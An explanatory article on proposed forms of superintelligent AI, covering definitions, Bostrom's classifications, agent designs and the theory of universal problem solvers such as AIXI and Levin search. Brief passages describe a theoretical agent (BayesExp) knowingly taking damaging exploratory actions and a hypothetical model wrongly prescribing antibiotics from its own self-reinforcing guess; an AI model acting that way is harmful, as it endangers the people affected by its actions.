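# Proposed forms of superintelligent AI: universal problem solvers, autonomous agents, swarms and AI researchers

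## What superintelligence means and how its proposed forms differ

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Researchers have proposed several designs for one. A universal problem solver is a single method meant to do well on any precisely stated problem. An autonomous agent pursues a goal by choosing its own actions over many steps. Others include a swarm of many AI agents working on one task and an AI that does research, including research on AI itself.

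The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to a mind that "greatly exceeds" human thinking ability in almost every field that matters to people. He had already used the term in his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

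Since September 2026, the US government's official name for AI of every kind has been "Super Intelligence". President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still write "AI", Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. AI developers mostly keep the older sense of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

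### Where human level ends and superintelligence begins

Superintelligence is usually compared with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a series of levels, including "Competent AGI", which matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. It places OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at the 99th percentile.

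Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive to such disagreements, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites authors who hold that AGI is already here. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could beat almost everyone on nine of the ten and fall below the median on the last. An average score would hide this weakness, which would probably make the system fail at some ordinary jobs.

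Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similarly loose, since it doesn't specify how much "greatly" is or which humans to compare with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a much stricter bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do this on virtually any problem, in a tenth of the time or less.

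The comparison is with a group of experts because a superintelligence might itself consist of millions of copies of one program, so comparing it with one person would tell us little. The experts are limited to tools from 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit, they could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system qualifies once adding a large group of people to it brings no improvement. They set it aside, partly because that bar could be far higher, and partly because somebody would still have to use the system to get results that people find worthwhile.

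Nobody will run the experiment with the experts, so the bar is more useful for indicating how capable a superintelligence would be than for testing whether a system is one. The bar is based on a mathematical measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run.

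To meet the bar, a system needs breadth as well as depth, which rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo. AlphaFold only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, though it does so more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). AlphaGo only plays the board game Go. Morris and colleagues rate breadth separately in their grid, where AlphaFold is "Superhuman Narrow AI" and AlphaGo is one level lower, at the 99th percentile. Computers have outperformed people at arithmetic for far longer, yet few would call a calculator superintelligent. One spectacular result from a general system isn't enough either, because the system must outperform people by the same margin in nearly all areas. Genewein and colleagues mention one such result, a blowup proof that OpenAI constructed using AI runs for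 the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A more formal treatment, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), separates competence at the work from the ability to work with others, which these definitions run together. Each person is a point on a graph with competence along one axis and coordination along the other. A firm that employs only people can reach any average of those points, and these averages fill a region. An AI is "supercompetent" when it is more competent than every person in every productive domain. It is "supercooperative" when output per member of an all-AI firm grows without limit as the firm grows. Only an AI that dominates the entire human region, coordination included, counts as superintelligent. This looks like a lower bar than the one Genewein and colleagues set, since an AI slightly ahead of the best person on both axes would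 clear it, but a brilliant machine that coordinates badly could still fall short.

### Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom's book classifies superintelligences in two ways that are easy to confuse. One divides them by how they surpass people, into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, none of which need be superintelligent, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's chapter guide for a reading group on the book, compares these forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

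Greater speed and greater numbers have different effects. In Grace's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person thinking and acting at ten times normal speed would have the answer in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Adding members to a group helps when a task can be split into parts done in parallel, but even then the members spend effort keeping each other informed.

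Bostrom argues that the differences between the forms fade in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the others. He says the forms differ in "direct reach" but share the same "indirect reach". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objected in a lecture, finding it odd to conclude that a merely faster intelligence could create the other forms. A fair reply is that ordinary human minds invented the computer after many centuries, and a fast mind gets through centuries of thought quickly. But this reply fails if some ideas are out of reach for a human kind of mind however long it thinks, because a faster one would miss them too.

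Bostrom's other classification says how people use a system and how much it does on its own. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's guide to that chapter, sets out the four "castes":

- An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow one.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next.
- A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range aims. The word sounds grander than it is, since an AI that quietly held down an office job would also qualify.
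- A tool is software that does not pursue goals at all, in the way that ordinary programs don't.

Grace suggests that the castes differ in how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how much say people keep in what it does. Bostrom thought that each caste could more or less imitate the others, so all of them could ultimately achieve the same things. The choice among them is mainly a question of control, and people have long debated whether oracles and tools are a real alternative to agents.

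The two classifications are independent. A laboratory could use a speed superintelligence as an oracle that only answers questions, or let a collective superintelligence act autonomously as a sovereign.

### The machine learning behind current systems

Bostrom wrote without any particular technology in mind, but most current proposals start from the language model. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

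Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. The standard measure of error is log-loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. The text includes worked equations, legal arguments and computer code, which a network cannot predict well without capturing a good deal of how they work.

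In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a system learns from the results of its own attempts. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts it to favour actions that bring more reward over time. For example, a language model might attempt a mathematics problem and receive a reward if its final answer is correct.

A trained model can also do better by computing for longer on a question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by producing many answers and keeping the best one. Computation used to answer a question is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. Genewein and colleagues note that it can make a model perform better than training alone would.

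*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes recent agents as large pretrained models with surrounding software for reasoning, memory and tool use. The model reads its goal and a record of what has happened so far, then proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe a strategy and an agent can execute the trades. How long an agent can work toward a goal depends partly on its context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, and on a memory system that carries information from one window to the next.

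This makes it harder to say what exactly is intelligent. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They accept the awkward result that the same model looks smarter in better software, as a person might with a calculator.

### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Whatever its design, an AI program differs from a brain in that its builders have the complete code and can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that follow from this and that widen as computing power grows:

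- Input and output speed: a language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Thinking speed. More computing power can make each chain of thought run faster or let more of them run side by side.
- Memory, both for what a system holds in mind at one moment and for what it retains. Current models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
- Moving between machines, which lets a system switch to better hardware, perhaps even while it is running.
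- Exact copying. A copy includes everything the original has learned, so one trained specialist can become a thousand, and operators can pause, back up or restart any of them.
- Sharing of experience: systems can store and replay each other's records, and identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments that training makes to their numbers.

A human population can do very little of this. Training a thousand surgeons takes decades, and the first surgeon can pass on experience to the others only by talking, writing and demonstrating.

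The power that feeds these advantages has been growing fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate about tenfold a year, from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms. (The product is 11.25, which they round down.)

The advantages on this list may be weaker than they appear. Bostrom's figure that electronic components run ten million times faster than neurons does not mean that an AI would think ten million times faster, because a large model performs a vast number of operations for each word it produces. Shared experience also has limits, since a record of what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to act. Genewein and colleagues relay Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for people because it forces them to compress the world into deep concepts, which a machine with fast input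 and output may never need to form. Training on human writing seems to pass on many of those concepts, but it is unclear whether it also passes on the ability to invent new ones.

### Four designs and four questions

The four proposed forms describe different aspects of a system, so one system can fit several of them. A universal problem solver is defined by the range of problems it handles, an autonomous agent by how it acts, a swarm by how many parts it has, and an AI researcher by what it works on.

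Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify existing systems in much this way, with separate ratings from 0 to 5 for autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 2 and a 3, so which of the two is more advanced depends on the property being compared.

Suppose a laboratory starts 500 copies of one language model, gives each a computer and access to a shared notebook, and tells the group to find a cheaper way to train the laboratory's next model.

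| Question | Design | The imagined group |
|---|---|---|
| What range of problems does it handle? | Universal problem solver | Only in part: the model can attempt most tasks that someone can put into text, with uneven results |
| How does it act? | Autonomous agent | Yes: it plans and runs its own experiments |
| How many parts does it have? | Swarm | Yes: 500 agents that coordinate through the notebook |
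| What does it work on? | AI researcher | Yes, and on AI itself |

In Bostrom's terms, the group surpasses people, if at all, mainly as a collective, and the laboratory uses it as a genie because it carries out one command and then stops. If the same 500 agents processed insurance claims instead, they would still be a swarm but would no longer do research. If a single agent did the original task, there would be no swarm, but the other entries in the table would stay the same. None of these entries makes the group superintelligent, because a group of 500 mediocre researchers would have the same ones.

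The same overlap appears among the routes that Genewein and colleagues see from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on several at once, with gains on one speeding up the others. That makes it hard to tell which route a result supports. If the imagined group found its cheaper training method, the cause might be the number of agents, their freedom to run experiments, or just a very good underlying model. Researchers could separate these explanations only by rerunning the work with one of them changed.

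## The universal problem solver in theory

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation, hoping it would work on problems of every kind. Its method, means–ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them and looks for an operation that reduces it. If something blocks the operation, the program makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it. For example, a traveller who wants to reach another city can reduce the distance by driving, but if the car has a flat tyre, the traveller must change it first.

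The program solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and proved some theorems in logic, but it didn't get much further. Its users had to supply the objects, the permitted operations and a table of which operations reduce which differences, so they did most of the work of understanding a problem themselves. Reducing differences is also a poor guide when the route to the goal first leads away from it. For example, placing the last few pieces of a Rubik's cube requires breaking up finished parts. Without a good guide the program has to search, and with ten possible operations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty steps.

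The modern ideal starts with a machine that isn't told what problem it faces and must work that out from what it observes.

### Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every hypothesis about the world as a computer program that could have produced the data so far. Many programs can produce the same data. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the Legg–Hutter score, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58 next. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

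Solomonoff made this preference exact by giving a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. He kept every program that fit the data, however long, and reweighted them as new data arrived. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the ingredients to Epicurus's principle of keeping every consistent hypothesis, Ockham's preference for the simplest one, and Bayes's rule for updating beliefs.

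Suppose there are only three hypotheses, A, B and C, with programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and the data then refute A.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Share at the start | Share once A is refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 78.0% | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 19.5% | 8/9 (88.9%) |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2.4% | 1/9 (11.1%) |

If B predicts that the next bit is 1 and C predicts 0, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 8/9. If the bit turns out to be 0, C then has all the remaining weight, even though it started with almost none.

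Solomonoff's full scheme does this with every possible program at once. How well it predicts depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of the true environment, $K(\mu)$, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove that the expected squared error of the predictions, added up over all time, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This is because the mixture gives the true environment a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the probability it gives the data is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$ times smaller than the true probability. That limits its total excess log-loss to $K(\mu)$ bits, and the squared error can't exceed the excess log-loss.

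For a world with a 1,000-bit description, the bound is about 693. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 on at most about 69,300 steps, however long the sequence runs. This guarantee assumes that the world is computable, but the predictor needs no other prior information about it.

### AIXI: planning over the mixture

A problem solver must also act. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, begins with an agent that already knows its environment exactly. Such an agent could in principle try out every course of action in advance and take the best, and Hutter remarks that the unrealistic assumption of full knowledge makes everything trivial. AIXI comes from replacing the known environment with Solomonoff's mixture. At step $t$ it takes the action

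$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.
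- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, numbered by step. The last sum covers every program that, when fed these actions, outputs exactly these observations and rewards, including the ones the agent has already received.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until $m$ steps ahead.
- The sums and maximums alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The agent can choose its best action at each future step, but it has to average over what the environment might do in response.
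- $\arg\max$ picks out the action that begins the best plan.

AIXI considers less likely hypotheses as well as the most likely one when it chooses an action. Suppose B and C from the table, with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9, are rival hypotheses about a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.2 under both. The right lever gives 0 under B and 1 under C. With one pull left, the left lever is better, since the right one has an expected reward of only 0.11. With ten pulls left, always pulling the left lever gives a total of 2. Pulling the right one first, and then staying with whichever turns out better, gives 2.71 on average, so AIXI tries the right lever. As Genewein and colleagues note, it explores only when the information is likely to lead to more reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

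### The Legg–Hutter score, and what the theory proves

The same weights define the Legg–Hutter score. For an agent $\pi$ it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. With just three environments, of complexity 3, 5 and 8, an agent that earns all the available reward in the most complex one and none in the others scores 0.004. An agent that earns half the available reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the most complex one scores 0.078, twenty times as much.

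*Universal Intelligence* applies this measure to real and imagined agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner scores higher. It keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, then takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, but thought they might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

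AIXI's top score means that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the chosen weights. This follows almost directly from the definition, because AIXI maximizes that average. AIXI can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note the first twelve times, but on the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. An intelligent player has learned to say yes by then and dies, while a less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive.

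Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments AIXI never approaches the best possible behaviour. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it never tries. The 2007 paper had described AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem behind this claim doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent could meet the theorem's conditions in that class.

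AIXI is a way of learning, so Genewein and colleagues would compare it with the methods used to train current systems, or else give it the same data as a trained model before comparing the two. Even then, a specialized method might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only once the set of tasks is broad enough.

### Searching through all programs

AIXI is a definition, not a procedure, but some actual algorithms for exactly stated problems have a claim to universality. The best known is the search that Leonid Levin published in 1973, which applies when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as with the factors of a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of length $\ell$ a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing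 time, checks every output and stops at the first correct one. One simple variant runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

If a program of length $\ell$ solves the problem in time $T$, including the time to check the solution, Levin search solves it in time at most $2^{\ell}\,T$. The factor $2^\ell$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in big-O notation, which ignores constant factors, Levin search is as fast as the best program.

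The constant makes Levin search useless for most purposes. Finding a 100-bit program, which holds about as much information as twelve characters of text, takes around $2^{100}\approx 1.27\times10^{30}$ trials. At $10^{18}$ steps a second and one step per trial, that is about 40,000 years. Ten more bits would make it 41 million years. AI's computing power grows tenfold a year, but that adds only 3.3 bits a year to the length of program that Levin search can find in a given time. At that pace, it would be more than two thousand years before Levin search could find programs of a thousand characters.

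Hutter's algorithm gets rid of the multiplying factor. It also handles problems that Levin search doesn't suit, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, where checking an answer can take as long as computing it. Three processes run in parallel:

- One, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible mathematical proofs in order. Whenever it comes to a proof that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit, it adds the program to a list.
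- Another, also with 10%, works out those time limits for the case at hand.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever listed program currently has the lowest limit.

For any program $p$ that provably solves the problem within a time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to work out the limit itself. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is thus only about five times slower than the fastest provably correct program, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. The proof requirement matters, because some problems have no fastest program at all, only an endless series of ever faster ones.

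The extra computation has moved into the constants. Hutter's bound on $c_p$ is $40\cdot 2^{L+1}$ times a term that grows as $L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. For a very short proof of 100 bits, the bound is about $10^{36}$ steps if the term is exactly $L^2$, or 32 billion years on the machine above. Hutter presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants, and wonders whether the programs that are fastest on enormous inputs will typically be slow on inputs of practical size.

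He also notes that researchers have used Levin search successfully on some difficult learning problems "when handled with care". This mostly means choosing a language in which the wanted program is short, which guides the search towards it. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. Breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of which positions are promising.

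### Computable approximations of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of everything. Hutter therefore proposed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overestimate this reward, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that it outperforms every other agent within the same limits, in a sense that relies on such proofs. Its computing time is of the order of $t\cdot2^l$, so with 100-bit programs it needs $2^{100}$ runs before every action. AIXItl shows that AIXI's incomputability can be worked around, but it's no more practical than AIXI.

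Veness and colleagues departed much further from the ideal and built a version that runs. Checking every possible future is infeasible beyond a few steps. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, each step can go 64 ways. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ futures per second would take about one second to look 10 steps ahead and 42 billion years to look 20 steps ahead. The team instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the more promising ones. For learning, they replaced the mixture over all programs with an efficiently computable mixture over models that predict what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, again with a preference for simpler models.

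According to Hutter's 2012 review, the agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, by trial and error without being given the rules. Hutter thought this finally quieted the complaint that the approach was only a theory. It showed that one general learner could pick up several different games. However, the games were very small, and the agent was no longer guaranteed to be universal, since most computable worlds don't fit its simplified models. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, concede in 2026 that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive and that AIXI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They suggest that pretraining a large model on internet text is a limited approximation of universal prediction.

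### The choice of universal machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, much as a text's length depends on its language. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed interpreter program. Changing the machine therefore changes every complexity, and the bound on prediction errors, by at most a constant.

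Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. One of their constructions, the "dogmatic prior", starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The rest of the weight goes on the ordinary mixture. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the weights make the agent 99% sure of the punishing world, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as the policy's own expected value is higher. Experience never corrects the belief, because an agent that follows the policy sees the same things whether or not it is in the punishing world.

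This is a legitimate universal prior, since every computable environment keeps some weight. An AIXI built on it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. In a game of predicting bits, it could be stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Conversely, the measure can be rigged so that doing nothing scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

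Using a "natural" machine instead of a contrived one might help, but nobody has managed to define "natural". Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short interpreters may not exclude the rigged machine in the example above. It needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine, and if the policy is simple, the interpreter in the other direction can be fairly short too. The requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

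Forcing the agent to explore more works better. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. However, it takes exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by falling into a trap, because every action counts as optimal once no action makes a difference. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of machine. Anyone hoping to build a problem solver therefore also has to find good starting assumptions, because the mathematics doesn't supply them.

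### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable worlds, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI, or a second AIXI for it to compete or cooperate with. In the formula, the agent is outside the world and exchanges messages with it, whereas any real system runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rebuild the theory around an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses is a whole universe, a single program that generates both the agent's behaviour and everything else. The guarantees of good prediction hold only if the true universe is among the hypotheses, but that universe contains an agent which is itself reasoning about all the hypotheses. To handle this circularity, they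 give every program access to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs with access to it will probably do.

A program could contradict the oracle by querying whether the program itself will output 1 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, with probabilities that make its answers consistent with what the program then does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Their agents can then predict one another without an endless regress of guesses about guesses.

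The theory can now describe an agent inside its own world, but they list several problems it leaves unsolved. The agents are still incomputable and rely on an oracle that nobody can build. They must all share this oracle, so their agreement is in a sense arranged beforehand. How an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure remains an open question. Dogmatic beliefs also remain and may get worse, because an agent that is unsure what kind of agent it is can take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

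### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to rule out universal problem solvers. All search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A version of the theorem holds for prediction. If all ten-bit sequences are equally likely and a predictor is given the first nine bits, two possible sequences remain, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every predictor is right half the time.

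The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, and a world like that would be almost pure noise. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Experience would be useless to both people and machines in such a world, but it is plainly useful in the actual one. The assumption also can't carry over to the Legg–Hutter score, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to a finite total.

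*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. The success of simple laws in physics is some evidence for the razor, but it's weaker evidence that the problems people care about, such as designing a drug or running a company, have short descriptions on any particular machine. A solver needs assumptions that fit those problems to do well on them, and the theory's only method for finding such assumptions is to start with nearly every possibility and learn from data.

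## Whether trained models can become general problem solvers

Language models get their starting assumptions from human writing. Genewein and colleagues argue that this might be enough to make them general problem solvers. Predicting data well amounts to compressing it, so training a large model on enough varied data should push it towards Solomonoff's universal predictor. Search and planning would then turn the predictor into a problem solver, as they do in AIXI. The link between prediction and compression has been proved. The claim about training has been proved only for an idealized kind of training, and the claim about search is a hope, though some good results support it.

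### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver run the same language model. To send a text, the sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among all possible first words, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and picks the segment that belongs to the actual word. The sender then divides that segment among the possible second words, and so on to the end of the text. The width of the final segment equals the probability $p$ that the model gave to the whole text, and identifying the segment takes at most about $-\log_2 p + 2$ binary digits (bits). If the model gave each of ten words a probability of 1/4, the segment is $2^{-20}$ wide and the message takes roughly 20 bits. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would shorten the message to roughly 10 bits.

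The quantity $-\log_2 p$ is the log-loss that pretraining reduces, so a lower loss means a smaller compressed file. Conversely, a compression scheme that stores a text in $L$ bits can serve as a predictor that gives the text probability $2^{-L}$.

The theorem doesn't establish which parts of the data a model compresses well. At 3 bits per word, a page of 1,000 words takes 3,000 bits. If one of those words is the answer to a hard equation, raising its probability from one in a hundred to near certainty saves 6.6 bits, or about 0.2% of the total. A model can therefore have a very low average loss and still fail to predict the few words that require solving a problem.

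### What training approximates

Suppose the training data come from many sources, where source $i$ supplies a fraction $w_i$ of the sequences and produces the sequence $x$ with probability $p_i(x)$. A model that gives $x$ the probability $q(x)$ then has an average loss of

$$\sum_x \bar p(x)\,\big[-\log_2 q(x)\big],\qquad \bar p(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$$

The loss is lowest when $q$ equals $\bar p$, the weighted mixture of all the sources, so perfect training would produce a Bayesian predictor even though nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it.

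For example, suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. The best prediction for the first toss is a 50% chance of heads. After one head, the odds are nine to one that the sequence comes from the first coin, so the best prediction for the next toss rises to 82%. A network that has learned to predict this way adapts to each coin without changing its parameters.

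If the sources were all possible computer programs, with shorter ones weighted more, the mixture would be Solomonoff's. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), training neural networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. Genewein and colleagues take the result to mean that this training method could in principle reach the universal limit.

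The argument that a trained network can in principle approach a mixture over everything computable assumes that the network can represent that mixture and that the optimizer finds it. If a network's design rules out the right hypothesis, the network can't learn it even with more computing power. The observed part of the argument is that performance has improved fairly predictably as developers added parameters, data and computing power. Internet text consists of what people chose to write down rather than a random sample of programs, so a language model approaches a mixture over the sources of human text, which may be far from a mixture over everything computable. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical case neither complete nor conclusive, and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as things that current models still do badly.

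### From predictor to problem solver

In AIXI, planning is a separate step on top of prediction, but Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that the predictor could in principle do most of the planning too. In practice, developers rely on test-time compute, and nobody knows how closely it matches the planning in the theory. The performance of today's models also levels off fairly quickly as test-time compute increases, so Genewein and colleagues don't expect longer thinking alone to turn an AGI into a superintelligence.

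Learning to predict what other people do can also prepare a model badly for acting itself. For example, a model might learn from doctors' notes that patients who got antibiotics usually had bacterial infections. The doctors had seen laboratory results that the notes leave out. If the model then prescribes an antibiotic on a guess, and treats its own prescription as the same evidence a doctor's would be, it becomes confident that the infection is bacterial. Genewein and colleagues list such "self-delusions" among the problems that might require major changes to current methods, though they say newer models have improved on all of them. Reinforcement learning helps because the model sees the results of its own actions.

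### Results in mathematics

The deepest results so far are in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that every polynomial map of a certain class can be undone by another polynomial map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. In August a team of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Anthropic, the run took eleven days, and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

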